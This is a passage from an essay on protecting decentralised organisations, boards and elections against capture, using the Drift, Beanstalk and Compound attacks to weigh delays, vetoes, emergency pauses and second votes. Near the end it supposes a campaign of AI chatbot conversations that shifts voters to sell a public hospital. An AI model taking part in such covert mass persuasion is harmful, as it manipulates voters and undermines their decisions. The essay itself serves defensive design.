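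A limited trial might also have helped. In a single transaction, the attackers listed their token, chose the source of its price, gave it the greatest possible value as collateral and lifted the withdrawal limits. c4lvin argues that a cap on how much a new token can count for as collateral, or a separate delay for raising that amount, would have stopped them from removing every safeguard at once.

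A delay at Wormhole, a service that moves assets between networks, held two of the thieves' transfers until late July, according to Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026). They were worth roughly $5 million at the prices on the day of the theft, less than 2% of the $295 million that Drift later counted as lost. According to c4lvin, Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, had the power to freeze the thieves' USDC but did not do so in the first hours, while they moved large sums through its transfer system.

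The transactions are on the public ledger, but investigators inferred who the thieves were. Drift first named the North Korean group that Mandiant blames for the Radiant Capital theft. In April, c4lvin advised against a firm conclusion because some of the laundering routes differed from those in earlier North Korean thefts. In June, Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant had conclusively attributed the attack to UNC6862, a North Korean group linked to others that had attacked similar platforms. None of these accounts mentions the use of AI.

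Drift has since reopened as Velocity. In its plans for the new exchange, Drift promised delays on all critical administrative actions, alerts about unusual proposals and a ban on approvals that never expire. Signers would also have to check each transaction outside the main signing screen, which would give them a better chance of understanding an alert.

### Beanstalk's delay came too early

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, had a delay in place when an attacker emptied it in April 2022. He submitted a proposal and waited 24 hours, after which an emergency function let him carry it out if holders of two-thirds of the voting power approved. The proposal looked like a donation to Ukraine, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023). *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that he had not yet put the contract with the real instructions on the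 ledger, so other members could not inspect it during the wait.

After the 24 hours were over, he borrowed about $1 billion, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on online organisations. He used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. In that transaction, he published the contract, used the borrowed money to get two-thirds of the votes, approved his own proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the total loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' account, reports about $77 million in stolen user assets.

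Beanstalk's 24-hour delay came before the vote, when members could not see the code or the majority that would approve it. Even an hour's delay between the vote and the payment would have stopped the attack, because the attacker needed the stolen funds to repay his loan in the same transaction. A delay should therefore start only when the final text, the code and the votes are all public. Beanstalk could also have counted only tokens that people had held for some time. Neither rule would stop someone who can afford to buy and keep a majority of the tokens.

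### At Compound, nobody could say no

On 24 July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by someone known as Humpy, made a proposal to Compound, an online lending organisation. The group asked Compound to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into a vault the group controlled. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the group had bought enough tokens on the open market to get the proposal through. It passed on 28 July by 51.84% to 48.16%, according to Haig's *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*.

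Compound's members disagreed about whether this was an attack. The sponsors had bought their tokens and won the vote. Their proposal, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (Tally, 2024), presented the vault as a way for COMP holders to earn a return. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports that critics feared the transfer would give Humpy enough tokens to influence later votes.

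Humpy had already made a proposal in May, and members had raised the alarm on Compound's forum before the July vote. But *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) points out that nobody at Compound had a veto. The opponents therefore could not have stopped a proposal once it had passed, even with a longer delay.

The money had not yet moved, however, so they could still bargain. On 29 July a Compound manager proposed a programme that would pay 30% of the organisation's current and future reserves to people who locked up their COMP tokens. Haig reports in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* that Humpy had asked for this programme in return for cancelling the vault proposal. The $24 million stayed where it was, but the group had won one vote and so got a Compound manager to propose a lasting change in how the organisation used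 its reserves.

### Emergency powers and vetoes

After the vote, Compound's members considered giving control of the timelock to a wallet that required several people's signatures. According to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, this would have let the wallet's signers propose and pass any measure. An attacker who gained control of enough signers could have taken the money without buying any tokens.

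Veto holders need only the power to cancel decisions, so an attacker who captures them can obstruct the organisation but can't pay himself. The members can limit the obstruction by allowing a two-thirds vote to override a veto and by denying veto holders any say over their own removal. A veto can also be too narrow to help. According to Blockworks, the directors of Drift's foundation can block actions that conflict with the law or the foundation's purpose, but only if those actions take place off the ledger, so they could not veto a harmful transaction on the exchange itself.

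Delays also hold back urgent repairs. If a smart contract's developers submit a fix for a flaw, the fix may have to wait seven days in public view before it takes effect. An attacker can work back from the fix to an exploit, which took an AI model under an hour in one of Anthropic's tests, and the organisation can't close the flaw until the wait ends. Counties face a similar problem while they wait for a security update to be certified, although attackers usually can't reach their scanners over the internet.

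Organisations therefore give someone the power to act at once, and attackers target that power. Beanstalk's attacker used a function named "emergencyCommit". At Drift, the thieves ignored the token holders' eight-day procedure and took over the council, which could act immediately. According to Blockworks, the council can still take emergency actions without a token-holder vote. An organisation should judge its delay by the fastest way to reach its money.

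It is safer to let the emergency group pause the system and nothing else. Payments stop while the repair goes through the normal delay, and nobody can exploit the flaw or take the funds in the meantime, provided the pause covers every route to them. But customers can't withdraw their money during a pause, and an attacker who captures the emergency group can shut the organisation down. The pause should therefore lapse after a few days unless a larger body renews it. A county can't pause an election on polling day, so it needs a fallback that works immediately, such as paper ballots and a printed voter list.

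Any decision to shorten the delay should also have to wait out the existing delay. If three trustees can cut it from seven days to zero with immediate effect, an attacker who controls them will do that before taking the money.

### Majorities that stay persuaded

A second vote works well against a lie that people can expose before that vote, but it is less reliable against persuasion. Suppose 48% of voters support a proposal to sell a public hospital, and a campaign of AI conversations raises that to 52% just before the first vote. In the American chatbot experiment, roughly a third of the gain remained after a month. If the same share remains at a second vote some months later, support will be 49.3% and the proposal will fail. But if the campaign repeats the conversations, it may get support back to 52% and win both votes.

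Some majorities also stay persuaded without further persuasion, and a second vote then confirms the first. The voters may have good reasons for their choice. Requiring repeated votes until they changed their answer would take the decision away from them, so a second vote can only test whether a majority lasts.

A second body also adds less protection if it is similar to the first. Two committees that rely on the same adviser and the same summary may both fall for the same deception.

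Delays and second votes also help an attacker who wants to block a sound decision, because he needs to defeat it in only one vote. A proposal with an 80% chance of passing each of two independent votes has only a 64% chance of passing both. After a 3–2 vote on a five-member board, he knows which three members supported the proposal, and he can spend the interval using persuasion or threats to get one of them to change sides. A shorter interval gives him less time to do this, but also gives honest members less time to discover a fraud.

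The losing side can also use the period before an election is certified to spread rumours about the count or pressure the officials who have to sign. Fixed deadlines limit this, and courts can enforce them, as one did in Arizona. The delay also doesn't let officials undo a deception like the fake recording of candidate A withdrawing, even if they expose it within a week.

The delay should depend mostly on how hard a decision is to reverse. A board can change a bad policy at its next meeting, but it may never recover a cryptocurrency payment. It might pay routine bills at once, hold larger payments for three days, and require a month's wait and a second vote before it sells a building or replaces the people who hold its cryptographic keys. The limit for immediate payments should apply to a week's total, so that an attacker can't avoid it by submitting many small bills.
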